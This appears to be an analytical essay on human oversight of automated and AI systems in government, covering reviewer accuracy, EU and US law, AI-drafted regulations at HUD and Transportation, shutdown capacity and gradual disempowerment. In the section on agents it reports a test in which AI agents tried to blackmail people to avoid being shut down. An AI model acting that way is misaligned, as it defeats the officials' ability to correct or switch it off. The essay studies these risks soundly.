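A reviewer with plenty of time and information may still approve warnings that she thinks are probably wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals likewise said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

A system can also make officials more lenient by shifting blame away from them. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. The state also introduced a score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended sentence range, yet their sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that a low score protected judges from political criticism for giving a lighter sentence.

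### What the law requires

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process sometimes requires a hearing in front of a human official. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that people on welfare must be able to appear before the official who decides whether to end their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits after reviewing the paperwork and to hold a hearing only later. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government.

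Coglianese and Lehr conclude that an accurate system could often meet this test without a prior hearing. They note that in *Mathews* the Court accepted an error rate of 3.3 percent, while other courts found rates of around 50 percent too risky. But the 3.3 percent counted only reversals on appeal, so an agency whose claimants seldom appeal could show a low error rate and avoid the hearings that would reveal its mistakes.

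Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are wide, and one lets a member state authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. Germany allows fully automatic administrative decisions where a law permits them and the official has no discretion.

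The word "solely" also gives agencies an easy way to avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. European data-protection authorities have said a token gesture is not enough and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only produced a score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

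The ruling brings the law closer to how people use scores, and it weakens the distinction between supportive and determinative use that Coglianese and Lehr relied on. But heavy reliance is hard to interpret. A 95 percent approval rate may mean that reviewers approve everything that looks normal, or that they carefully check a system that is right 95 percent of the time.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

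- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the danger of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The agencies that use the system must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

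Article 14 covers most of what the studies suggest reviewers need to know and be able to do. It includes less about time and does not specify how many errors reviewers must catch. Requiring awareness may also achieve little. The Joint Research Centre told participants that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, and their choices still shifted toward its bias.

American federal guidance is less detailed. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year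 to comply and must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements, but their chief AI officers can waive them. As with the SCHUFA ruling, whether the memorandum applies depends on how heavily officials rely on a system's output, and an agency can easily understate that reliance.

### Whether a duty to review restores control

Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies give an appearance of safety to systems that agencies should not use. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output. Green would require agencies to justify a system before adopting it, produce evidence that their form of oversight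 works, and submit both to public review.

Staff in Allegheny County did catch mistakes, which suggests that Green's first claim is too broad. He could answer that hardly any policy requires the conditions that helped them, such as independent records and experience working without a score. His second claim is harder to dismiss. Under Article 22, adding a reviewer can make a prohibited system lawful, so an agency gains the legal benefit even if the reviewer catches nothing. Michigan's investigators, for instance, failed to stop thousands of the fraud findings that the state later reversed.

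Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price are more hopeful in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a person to a system without thinking about what that person is for, and they argue that a person and a machine together can fail in ways that neither would alone. But they think review can work if lawmakers first decide on the person's role and then provide what it requires. The role might be, for example, to correct errors, act in an emergency, explain decisions, treat people with dignity or take responsibility.

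These roles need different arrangements. Someone who corrects errors needs independent information and time. Someone who protects a claimant's dignity needs to meet her and listen, and may be worth employing even if she seldom changes the result. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, also connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing bias. An agency might hire people for one role and claim credit for another. For example, employing officials to explain decisions to claimants doesn't show that anyone has checked those decisions.

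The agency can test how well its reviewers correct errors, much as it tests its software. It could secretly place 300 files with known errors among the million files and stop any of those wrong decisions before they take effect. If reviewers caught 60 of the errors, the agency would know that they catch about a fifth. It could also include files with decisions known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. The test would also help explain a 95 percent approval rate, because careful reviewers would catch many more of the planted errors than careless ones.

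The agency could also have reviewers record their own view of some cases before they see the system's output, although this takes longer. It would need to assign blame fairly, for example by examining mistaken approvals as closely as mistaken overrides. Someone should also study the overrides as a group. If Allegheny's managers had compared the calls where staff disagreed with the tool, they might have noticed how many records contained false zeros.

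These measures answer Green's objection only if they are a condition of using the system. If an agency tests its reviewers, finds that they catch a fifth of the errors and keeps using the system unchanged, it has documented the problem without fixing it. Green's demand for evidence in advance and the design approach of Crootof, Kaminski and Price are therefore more compatible than their tone suggests.

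### Switching off a whole system

Reviewers who keep finding the same error need someone who can stop the system. The head of an agency normally has the legal authority to do so, though a contractor may control the computers. Others, such as courts, can sometimes force the agency to act. In 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a system that searched combined public records for signs of welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

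The official with the authority to stop the system may not learn of the problem. Allegheny's staff saw the odd scores one at a time, and no single call showed that the tool had a fault. An agency therefore needs a way for reviewers to get their doubts to that official. Tripwires like those Cuéllar and Huq suggest would also help, because an official who has to build the case for stopping from scratch can easily decide to wait for more evidence.

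The greater difficulty is that an agency that switches off the software may have too few officials to decide claims without it. Suppose an official needs 45 minutes to decide a claim without the software. Deciding a million claims a year would take 455 full-time officials. If the agency has kept only its 50 reviewers, they can decide about 110,000 claims a year, or 11 percent. After one month, about 74,000 people would be waiting for a decision. An agency head who learned that the system made the wrong decision for 5 percent of claimants could reasonably leave it on, because switching it off would hurt many more people, at least at first.

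The harm from shutting down a system depends on what the system was doing. Stopping software that accuses people of fraud delays some accusations, which the agency can tolerate, but stopping software that approves benefits leaves people without money for rent. Switching off the automatic pipeline system would leave the valves open, which is safe only if inspectors can still find the pipes that are about to burst. Coglianese and Lehr treat the power to disable a system as much the same in all these cases, but it gives officials far more control in the fraud case than in the other two.

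Shutting down the system also doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. If the hypothetical agency discovers after a year that 5 percent of its decisions were wrong, its reviewers must find and correct 50,000 decisions while also processing new claims by hand.

The agency can prepare for this by having officials decide a random 5 percent of claims without the software, which would occupy about 23 of them. They would keep their skills, train newcomers and produce decisions to compare with the system's. In an emergency, these officials and the 50 reviewers could not decide every claim, but they could take over the refusals, which do the most damage. Suppose the system refuses 15 percent of claims. The agency could let it go on approving claims and send all 150,000 refusals a year to the 73 officials, who would have time to decide about 160,000. Some people would receive money they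 should not have, but nobody would lose a benefit because of a faulty program. The arrangement depends on keeping the 23 officials through years in which the software seems to work, even though any budget review will find that a computer could do their work much faster.

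## Language models and agents in government agencies

Every system described so far has a narrow job, such as rating pipelines, picking travellers or flagging claimants, so an official checking it knows what kind of output to expect. Language models accept tasks in ordinary words, so one model can summarise a statute, draft a regulation, answer a claimant's letter or write another program. This casts doubt on three premises of the 2017 argument: that software cannot compose the content of a rule from nothing, that each use needs its own data and its own numerical goal, and that a learning system is "autonomous" only in a very limited sense.

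### Drafting from a blank page

Coglianese and Lehr expected some automatic drafting. In a footnote, they mentioned programs that wrote sports reports and imitation episodes of the sitcom *Friends*, and suggested that software could write the factual sentences in a rule document by copying the pattern of old ones. They said people would have to write the parts that depended on the rule's purpose, because language software could not produce complete thoughts "de novo". People would also have to write the candidate rules from which an algorithm chose.

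This limit doesn't apply to language models because of how developers train them. During training, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of documents, and the software adjusts the model's settings to make the correct word more probable. A model that predicts well across statutes, engineering manuals and complaint letters has learned how people write such documents and much of what they contain. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text. An official who wants a rule on machine guards therefore doesn't have to supply labelled rules or a list of candidates. The model will draft a rule that names the employers it covers, sets a deadline and proposes a fine.

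The premise about drafting is therefore out of date, but the reasons behind it hold up better. A draft rule with a $300,000 fine still does not address the value judgements or the uncertain effects that Coglianese and Lehr thought would keep such choices with people. The figure may appear only because similar figures are common in old regulations, and nobody has worked out how employers would respond to it. But the draft looks complete, and an official could publish it. A programmer in 2017 who could not put a number on a contested value had to stop and ask somebody, whereas a language model fills the gap with plausible text. People therefore make the judgement only if they notice that one is needed.

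### A goal in words

A language model still has an objective function, as the 2017 argument requires, but the developer chose it, and it rewards predicting text and earning good ratings. The agency states its own goal only in the instruction it gives the model. People still specify something at every stage, though much of it is vaguer than before.

| What people specify | A system that an agency fits to its own records | A language model |
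|---|---|---|
| Goal | A number to maximise or minimise | An instruction in ordinary words |
| Data | The agency's labelled cases | The developer's text, plus any documents the agency supplies |
| Options | A list, such as "close" and "leave open" | Anything the model can write |
| Cost of each kind of error | A ratio or a threshold | Often nothing, unless the instruction mentions it |
| Test | Cases held back from training | Whatever test the agency devises |

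Language models have an advantage over models that work only with numbers, because their training text is full of unwritten norms that an average of squared errors leaves out. If an agency asks a language model whether to close a pipeline during a cold spell, the model may well mention the hospital that the pipeline heats, even though no programmer wrote a rule about hospitals.

The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate what an instruction implies. Anyone can work out that a cost ratio of 20 gives a threshold of 4.8 percent, but if the instruction is to close pipelines that pose "an unacceptable risk", the threshold depends on the model, the wording and, to some extent, chance. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) explains that a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. It may also tell users what they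 seem to want to hear, and over a long conversation it may come to treat a user's assumptions as established facts.

Ascher suggests asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. This works well against random mistakes. If a model misreads a statute 10 percent of the time by chance, it will misread it three times in a row only once in a thousand attempts. But if something in the statute's wording misleads the model every time, all three answers will agree and be wrong.

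### Models that write reward functions

Coglianese and Lehr wrote that learning systems "do not set their own objective functions". Software can now write objective functions for other software. *Eureka* (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions, the objective functions of reinforcement learning, for simulated robots. Even specialists find reward functions difficult to write, because a robot hand rewarded only for finishing a task may never find the solution by chance, while one rewarded for partial progress may never finish.

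The language model reads a description of the task and the simulation's code, and writes several reward functions. Other software trains a simulated robot with each function and measures its performance. The language model then receives a written summary of the results and revises the most successful function, and the process repeats. The resulting robots did at least as well as robots trained with reward functions written by human experts on every task in one set, and on 15 of 20 tasks in a harder set that required dexterous hands. Most of the model's functions correlated only weakly with the human ones, and some that performed much better contradicted human intuition.

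People still chose the tasks and the final measure of success. An agency that used this method would do the same, and in the invented pipeline network its choice of measure would determine how many segments are closed. Suppose the staff ask for a system that keeps people safe without cutting off gas needlessly, and a language model writes three objective functions that treat a missed failure as 5, 20 or 60 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If the staff judge the results by the number of missed failures, the ratio of 60 does best, and the system closes all 1,000 segments. If they judge by the share of correct decisions, the ratio of 5 does best, with 96 percent, and the system closes 20. In either case, the staff would determine the ratio through their choice of measure, without anyone at the agency choosing it directly.

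The robots were also trained in a simulator, where a bad reward function wasted only computing time and anyone could see whether a robot hand had done its job. An agency has no such test for most of its aims. If good reward functions often look strange to experts, as they did in *Eureka*, an official cannot approve one just because it looks sensible.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Coglianese and Lehr used "autonomous" to mean that a learning system could run continuously and automatically turn its outputs into regulatory actions. They acknowledged that such a system might produce unexpected results, but its possible actions were known in advance. The pipeline system they imagined, for example, could either send a shut-off order or not send one.

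An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, without anyone approving each step. The surrounding software gives the model an instruction and access to tools such as a database search or an email account. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. An agent instructed to reduce the risk of a pipeline rupture before the weekend might search inspection records, write to the operator or draft a shut-off order, and the agency's officials would not have listed any of these steps beforehand.

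Officials do choose an agent's instructions and permissions. Permissions limit an agent more reliably, because an instruction not to contact operators works only if the model follows it, while an agent without an email account cannot email them. But permissions are hard to choose well because the risk can come from combining them. Access to confidential accident reports does little harm by itself, as does the ability to send email, but an agent with both could disclose the reports.

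Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time. Some agents do better because they detect and correct their own mistakes. An official could approve each step, but making 50 decisions per task would remove much of the reason for using an agent. She could instead read the log of everything the agent did, which is more than a supervisor can usually get from a human subordinate, but the log for 1,000 tasks would have 50,000 entries.

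Agents also make it less certain that officials can switch a system off. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned in September 2025 that agents could misinterpret a user's goal or act unethically to achieve it. FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) quotes the office's example of a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. The test was built to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not show how often this would happen in a benefits office. But it does undermine the 2017 argument's assumption that a system cannot interfere with the power to "pull the plug". An agent with an email account has at least one way to interfere with the official who wants to switch it off, while a random forest that rates pipelines has none.

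According to ProPublica, Justin Ubert, who works on cybersecurity at the Federal Transit Administration, predicted at a meeting in January 2026 that people would eventually only monitor interactions between one AI system and another. He said many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down.

### A tool for repealing housing rules

The documents that show most clearly how an agency might put a goal into words come from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, presented HUD's staff with a tool called SweetREX for finding regulations to repeal. Its guides and slides, which HUD released after a freedom-of-information request, make up HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). They describe this process:

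1. The software compares each section of a regulation with the statutes that authorise it, and says whether any statute requires the section.
2. It recommends keeping the section or deleting all or part of it, with an explanation.
3. Policy staff and lawyers go through the recommendations in a spreadsheet and mark whether they agree.
4. The software drafts the legal documents for the repeal, and lawyers edit them.
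5. Once the public has commented, the software groups the comments by argument. Staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and the software drafts it.

DOGE told staff that they would make all the decisions. It also claimed that a lawyer's work on each section would fall from 30 hours to 1.2, and that the time for analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments would fall from 10 hours to twelve minutes. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official said that such estimates bore little relation to real rulemaking, where reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules that the department was trying to finish quickly.

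SweetREX had nine criteria and more than 8,000 words of instructions in place of an objective function. One criterion is whether a regulation lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute, which a lawyer can check by reading the statute. Another is whether the costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits", which requires evidence about costs and benefits. The slide listing the information supplied to the model mentions only statutes. DOGE promised that the draft documents would include basic estimates of economic impact, with more complex ones to follow in about a month. If the model had to choose sections without these estimates, it could judge costs only from the regulation's wording and its own general training.

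The criteria also favour deletion. All nine describe faults that a regulation might have, and only the one about costs mentions what the public gains from it. The reviewers' guide calls the proposed eliminations "the default case". A reviewer must write three or four sentences to keep a section that the software would delete, but only about one to delete a section that it would keep. To accept the software's recommendation, she only has to select "agree". If the software wrongly marks 50 sections for deletion and tired reviewers accept every recommendation, all 50 go forward for repeal, whereas they would stay if the default were to keep them.

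The best evidence of actual errors comes from a July 2025 Washington Post report, parts of which are reproduced in Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. A HUD employee told the Post that in a couple of places the software had wrongly marked a regulation as going beyond its statute, because "the AI read the language wrong". This is one person's account and gives no error rate, but it does show that staff caught some mistakes. According to a DOGE slide obtained by the Post, the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks, and DOGE hoped to cut about half of some 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026.

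The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* overstates those decisions by calling them deletions, since a decision in a spreadsheet does not repeal a rule. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that the documents do not show whether HUD ever rescinded a rule on the tool's advice. HUD does not list the tool in its public inventory of AI uses. The idea has spread beyond HUD. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported its own tool, which identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. The White House budget office has issued a version of SweetREX for planning repeals, according to Democracy Forward, a legal group that is suing for more records. A bill in the House would have the budget office run an AI review of federal rules every year, though each agency would decide what to do about the results.

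Coglianese and Lehr expected agencies to publish the objective function of an algorithm. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the full set of instructions. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that HUD has withheld more than 100 documents about its use of the tool and argued that a privilege for internal deliberations covers AI prompts. In the slides it released, HUD removed the contents of a page on setting "a high threshold for compliance." The public can therefore read the nine criteria but cannot see how strictly the software was supposed to apply them.

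### Drafts in twenty minutes

The Department of Transportation wants to use a language model to write rules as well as repeal them. In December 2025, a presenter showed more than 100 department employees how Google's Gemini could draft a proposed rule, ProPublica reported the following month. He said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. When given a topic from the audience, it produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. Employees understood that their future job would be to proofread.

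The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues in January that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said he did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, and that "We want good enough." By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. The department is also responsible for pipeline safety, so the agency in Coglianese and Lehr's imagined case may one day use AI to draft its rules, whether or not it ever uses a machine to close valves.

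British officials used a language model tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). The government says that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

Twenty-two hours comes to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. At a minute each, they could have read about 1,300, or 2.6 percent. A random sample of that size is large enough to check whether the software usually puts responses under the right theme, but it has only a 2.6 percent chance of including a single letter from an engineer who has spotted a dangerous flaw. An American agency must respond to every significant comment, however few people make it, and a court may strike down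 a rule if the agency misses one.

Language models can also find mistakes that officials have missed. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that flagged a flaw in online casino legislation. The flaw was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax, and the prime minister has since encouraged parliament to use such tools to check bills. This use is much safer than drafting, because after a false alarm a lawyer only has to reread the clause.

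### Whether reading the draft is enough

A draft rule, unlike an automatic shut-off order, binds nobody until an official adopts it, so people can read, correct or reject it first. American law also normally requires public comment, and Ascher's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) explains that courts can set aside a rule that is arbitrary or badly explained. The same normally applies to repealing a rule. These checks are a strong defence of the 2017 conclusion, and a convincing one for a single important rule that experts read closely.

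Human review becomes weaker as the number of drafts grows. A language model speeds up writing far more than careful reading, and the Transportation Department has lost people who could do the reading. According to ProPublica, the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, after President Trump returned to office. Ascher argues in his essay on first principles that an agency should use language models only as much as its staff can properly review, and should not use them at all where checking an answer takes as much work as producing it. For example, a lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one case, but to check that it is consistent with every relevant case, she has to do the research herself.

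Readers also find errors in a text more easily than omissions. The employees at the demonstration noticed that the draft had no regulation in it, but few readers would notice the lack of an exemption for dialysis clinics unless they had already thought about dialysis clinics. The administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling, whom Ascher quotes, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An official who writes a rule herself has to consider whom it will affect.

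Some rule changes do not go through the full public process. The HUD guide lets staff recommend a "direct final rule", a faster procedure for routine changes that are unlikely to draw serious objections, and SweetREX drafts the papers for both this procedure and the full one. If the staff member who decides that a repeal is routine has relied on the software's explanation, the public may get only a brief chance to point out what the software misread. The public cannot comment on letters to individual claimants, though a claimant may be able to appeal.

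Courts remain the last check. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned that judges may overturn rules because of how agencies used AI to make them. Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports growing concern that agencies will find rules made with AI harder to explain and defend. The risk of losing in court gives agencies a reason to be careful, but courts act slowly and only when someone sues. Judges also look mainly at the reasons an agency gives. Those reasons used to be fair evidence that somebody had thought about the problem, because they took people a long time to write. They are weaker evidence now that a language model can justify keeping a rule or repealing it with equal fluency.

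Ascher does not think these problems are wholly new, since senior officials have always relied on fallible juniors. He wants reviewers to see the instructions given to the model as well as its output, so they can tell whether someone steered it towards a conclusion. He also suggests that agencies run models on the comments from past rules and compare the results with what their own staff found. Both ideas are practical, and the first would require HUD to show at least its reviewers the instructions it keeps from the public.

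### Borrowing the rules that govern agencies

If officials are going to delegate work to language models anyway, the law already has a body of rules for delegating power to experts whom one cannot fully supervise. Legislatures know less about drug safety or aviation than the agencies they create, and agencies sometimes pursue aims of their own. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes to treat AI systems in much the same way:

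- Each delegation should have a specific and limited purpose and a clear guiding principle, as Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle".
- Some decisions, such as the use of autonomous AI by the military, may be too important to delegate without close human direction.
- The system should give reasons and follow a set procedure, so that people can check how it reached a decision even if they cannot judge the decision itself.
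- Members of the public should be able to comment, and the system should have to address what they say.
- An accountable person may still have to accept or reject the most important results.

Caputo's analysis, which he calls preliminary, is about the governance of AI itself. His examples include an AI system that proposes when a company should test its models for dangerous abilities, and one that decides where the company's safety testers should look. But the rules come from administrative law, which raises the question of how well they would work if an agency applied them to its own software.

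HUD's process would meet several of them on paper. SweetREX had a limited purpose and nine written principles, and it explained each recommendation. Lawyers and policy staff made the final decisions, and the public could normally comment on a proposed repeal. But the principles were vague, the explanations were sometimes wrong, and the default favoured deletion. The intelligible-principle test is too lenient to catch any of these problems, so anyone who borrows it for software would need to apply it far more strictly than courts do.

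The rule about reasons also needs changing. Caputo points out that the law requires an agency to give its true reasons, not a plausible justification made up afterwards. He hopes researchers will meet this standard for AI by studying a model's inner workings and monitoring the reasoning it writes down before it answers. If they succeed, officials might learn more about why a model reached a conclusion than about why a colleague did. But this works only if the written reasoning actually produced the answer, and an agency that buys a model from a company can seldom verify that itself.

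Administrative law also works partly because agencies consist of people. An agency head who ignores the law may have to face a hostile committee or resign, and a civil servant who sees something wrong can refuse to go along with it or tell a journalist, as the staff of HUD and the Transportation Department did. None of this deters a language model, so the penalties have to fall on the officials who use it. The law must therefore identify those officials before anything goes wrong.

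Caputo's rules do the least to address speed. Courts and legislatures can oversee agencies because agencies take months or years to make a rule. Ascher's limit on volume would help. If an agency had ten lawyers who each worked 1,650 hours a year, and a careful review of one section took ten hours, they could review about 32 sections a week. By DOGE's own account, the software at HUD was processing more than 500 a week.

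## Many limited systems and control of the state as a whole

An agency whose lawyers cannot keep up with its software can use the software less. Nobody makes that choice for the government as a whole, because each agency decides separately what to automate. Coglianese and Lehr conclude from the limits of individual systems that humans will remain in control of government. That conclusion doesn't follow, because even if every system has limits and an official in charge of it, there may be nobody in control of their combined effect.

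### Shared records and shared staff

Suppose the tax, benefits and housing agencies each use software to flag possible fraud, and each program wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. If the mistakes are independent, all three programs will flag about one honest person in 8,000. But if the benefits and housing programs repeat the tax agency's flag, all three will flag one honest person in 20. A caseworker who sees three warnings may treat them as strong evidence, though two of them are copies. Each agency could still truthfully report that its error rate is 5 percent and that its officials have the right to overrule the software.

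Some governments already link their records closely enough for this to happen. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) describes Estonia's X-Road, which gives any organization that needs a person's records instant access to them, within limits meant to prevent abuse. Such links can also help people, because correcting a mistake at its source can correct it everywhere, provided the other agencies also withdraw any conclusions they drew from the old record.

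Agencies can depend on one another for staff as well. Suppose 20 benefits offices each need 100 officials to decide claims by hand. Each office buys software and keeps ten officials, planning to borrow five from each of the other 19 if its system fails. The plan works if only one system fails, because that office would have 105 officials. But if all 20 offices bought the same program and a fault stops it everywhere, 200 officials will have to do the work of 2,000. Each office made a reasonable choice given the staff the others had, and a legislature reviewing the purchases one at a time would have had little reason to refuse any of them.

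### Losing the experts

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled residents at home to assess how much care they needed. To save money, the state's Department of Human Services then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm, so the people who understood the work were no longer making the decision by the time anyone noticed the harm. *The Automated Administrative State* reports that the algorithm reduced care for nearly half the recipients and cut an amputee's hours because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. The claimants' lawyers found errors that the officials and their contractors had missed and often lacked the expertise to find. A federal court ordered the state to stop using the algorithm.

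Calo and Citron think that cases like this undermine the reason for giving agencies power. Congress relies on agencies because they have expertise and can respond to new conditions faster than a legislature. Officials who hand decisions to software they cannot explain or adjust no longer offer either advantage, and Congress could just as well hire the software company itself. Calo and Citron think human contractors pose less of a problem, because a contractor who knows the subject can still give reasons and adapt.

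Coglianese sees automation as a gain in expertise, because he judges expertise largely by accuracy. He cites the Veterans Administration, which adopted an algorithm because it was better than experienced psychiatrists at predicting which veterans were at high risk of suicide. Both sides can be right about the same agency, since its forecasts may improve while fewer people understand the problem. That loss of understanding will matter when conditions change and someone has to notice that the old patterns no longer hold.

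The evidence for a general loss of expertise is limited. Calo and Citron concede that their examples come from lawsuits, which may have exposed only the worst systems or only a small part of a larger problem. Most of the examples concern state agencies, and courts intervened in several. Calo and Citron also say that agencies often automate because they lack money. An agency may therefore automate because it has already lost its experts, in which case banning the software would not bring them back.

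### Decisions the public cannot follow

Even if officials understood every system, another problem would remain, which the philosopher John Danaher described in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He used "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand the reasons for them. Algorithms that people cannot follow reduce both participation and understanding, so a government could lose legitimacy even while its decisions improved. Danaher doubted that resisting such systems or finding ways to live with them would fully solve the problem.

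One objection is that few citizens have ever followed how a pension office or a central bank reaches its decisions. Coglianese adds that American courts have never required anything close to complete transparency. In his view, an agency can usually justify a system by disclosing the system's goal and the kind of data it uses, and by showing that it meets the goal at least as well as the current method.

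Such a general explanation leaves out the reason for the individual decision. Nobody needed training in statistics to see that "no foot problems" was a bad reason to cut the Arkansas amputee's care, but he could not have disputed it if he had learned only that the software had passed its tests. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) would go further and, in many cases, require a human to give the reasons and respond to the person's arguments, since a chatbot can now produce text that looks like reasoning.

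Danaher's worry is more serious for a whole state than for one benefits office. A claimant can appeal a decision she does not understand, but voters have no comparable remedy if dozens of linked systems together make housing harder to get. They may not be able to tell which agency caused the problem, or which party has promised to address it.

### Why governments need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over states, economies and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. In their view, a government serves its people partly because of elections and partly because it needs them to pay taxes, work as officials, soldiers and police officers, and willingly obey the law. People can refuse to do these things, so the government has a practical reason to keep them reasonably content.

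Workers have less leverage over a government that relies less on taxing their wages. If taxes on wages supply half of a government's revenue and a third of all workers strike, the government loses about 17 percent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If those taxes supply only 5 percent because machines do most of the work, the same strike costs it less than 2 percent. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd have similar leverage, which they would lose if the government could send machines instead.

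The steps of the argument, as it concerns states, have very different support.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Governments depend on people's taxes, work and cooperation. | Evidence: present-day states plainly do. |
| This dependence is one reason that governments serve people. | Partly evidence: history, and the record of states that live on oil revenue. |
| AI will replace much of the work that governments and taxpayers do. | Forecast |
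| Governments will then respond less to what people want. | Forecast, by analogy with oil states |
| Declining human influence in politics, the economy and culture will each speed up the others. | Forecast, though money already influences law |
| People will be unable to regain their influence. | Forecast, with the least support |

The comparison with oil states is the best evidence for the middle of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research into rentier states, whose governments live on income from natural resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. These states often have weak democratic institutions, but it is hard to separate the effect of oil from the effects of their other features. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government comes to depend less on its people, which is a reason for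 some optimism about countries that already have them.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the limits in the 2017 argument would not prevent this loss of influence. They argue that society can drift away from what people want even if each AI system does what its operators intend. Tax software could collect the right tax, welfare software could pay the right benefits, and officials could still set every objective function, but the government would have fewer reasons to choose objectives that most people like.

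### Slow adoption and resistance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the critics of predictive systems mentioned earlier, doubt that the change will come fast enough to leave people helpless. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its effects to unfold over decades. They regard it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

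Their reasoning depends on the difference between what a model can do and what organisations do with it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products, and both from the spread of those products, as people first try them and then adapt their work to them. Each stage takes time, because a company has to turn a model into a useful product, an agency has to reorganise its work around it, and both have to comply with the law. A model that does well on tests may still be little use in a benefits office. During these delays, people can find faults and write rules.

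The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both parts of this case, denying that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling systems that do not share their aims. Evidence from government on the speed of adoption is mixed. American housing officials had a language model reviewing their regulations within weeks, while many agencies still run decades-old software. Slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system both harmed a great many people without advanced technology. Slow adoption gives officials time to react, but in both of those cases they took years to do so.

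In their guide on the website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the social effects of powerful technologies emerge from complicated interactions with people, and that people usually cannot predict these effects from the technology alone. They do not claim that control of each system guarantees a good result for society. Their point undermines confident forecasts of disempowerment and, equally, predictions about the future of the state based on the limits of learning algorithms.

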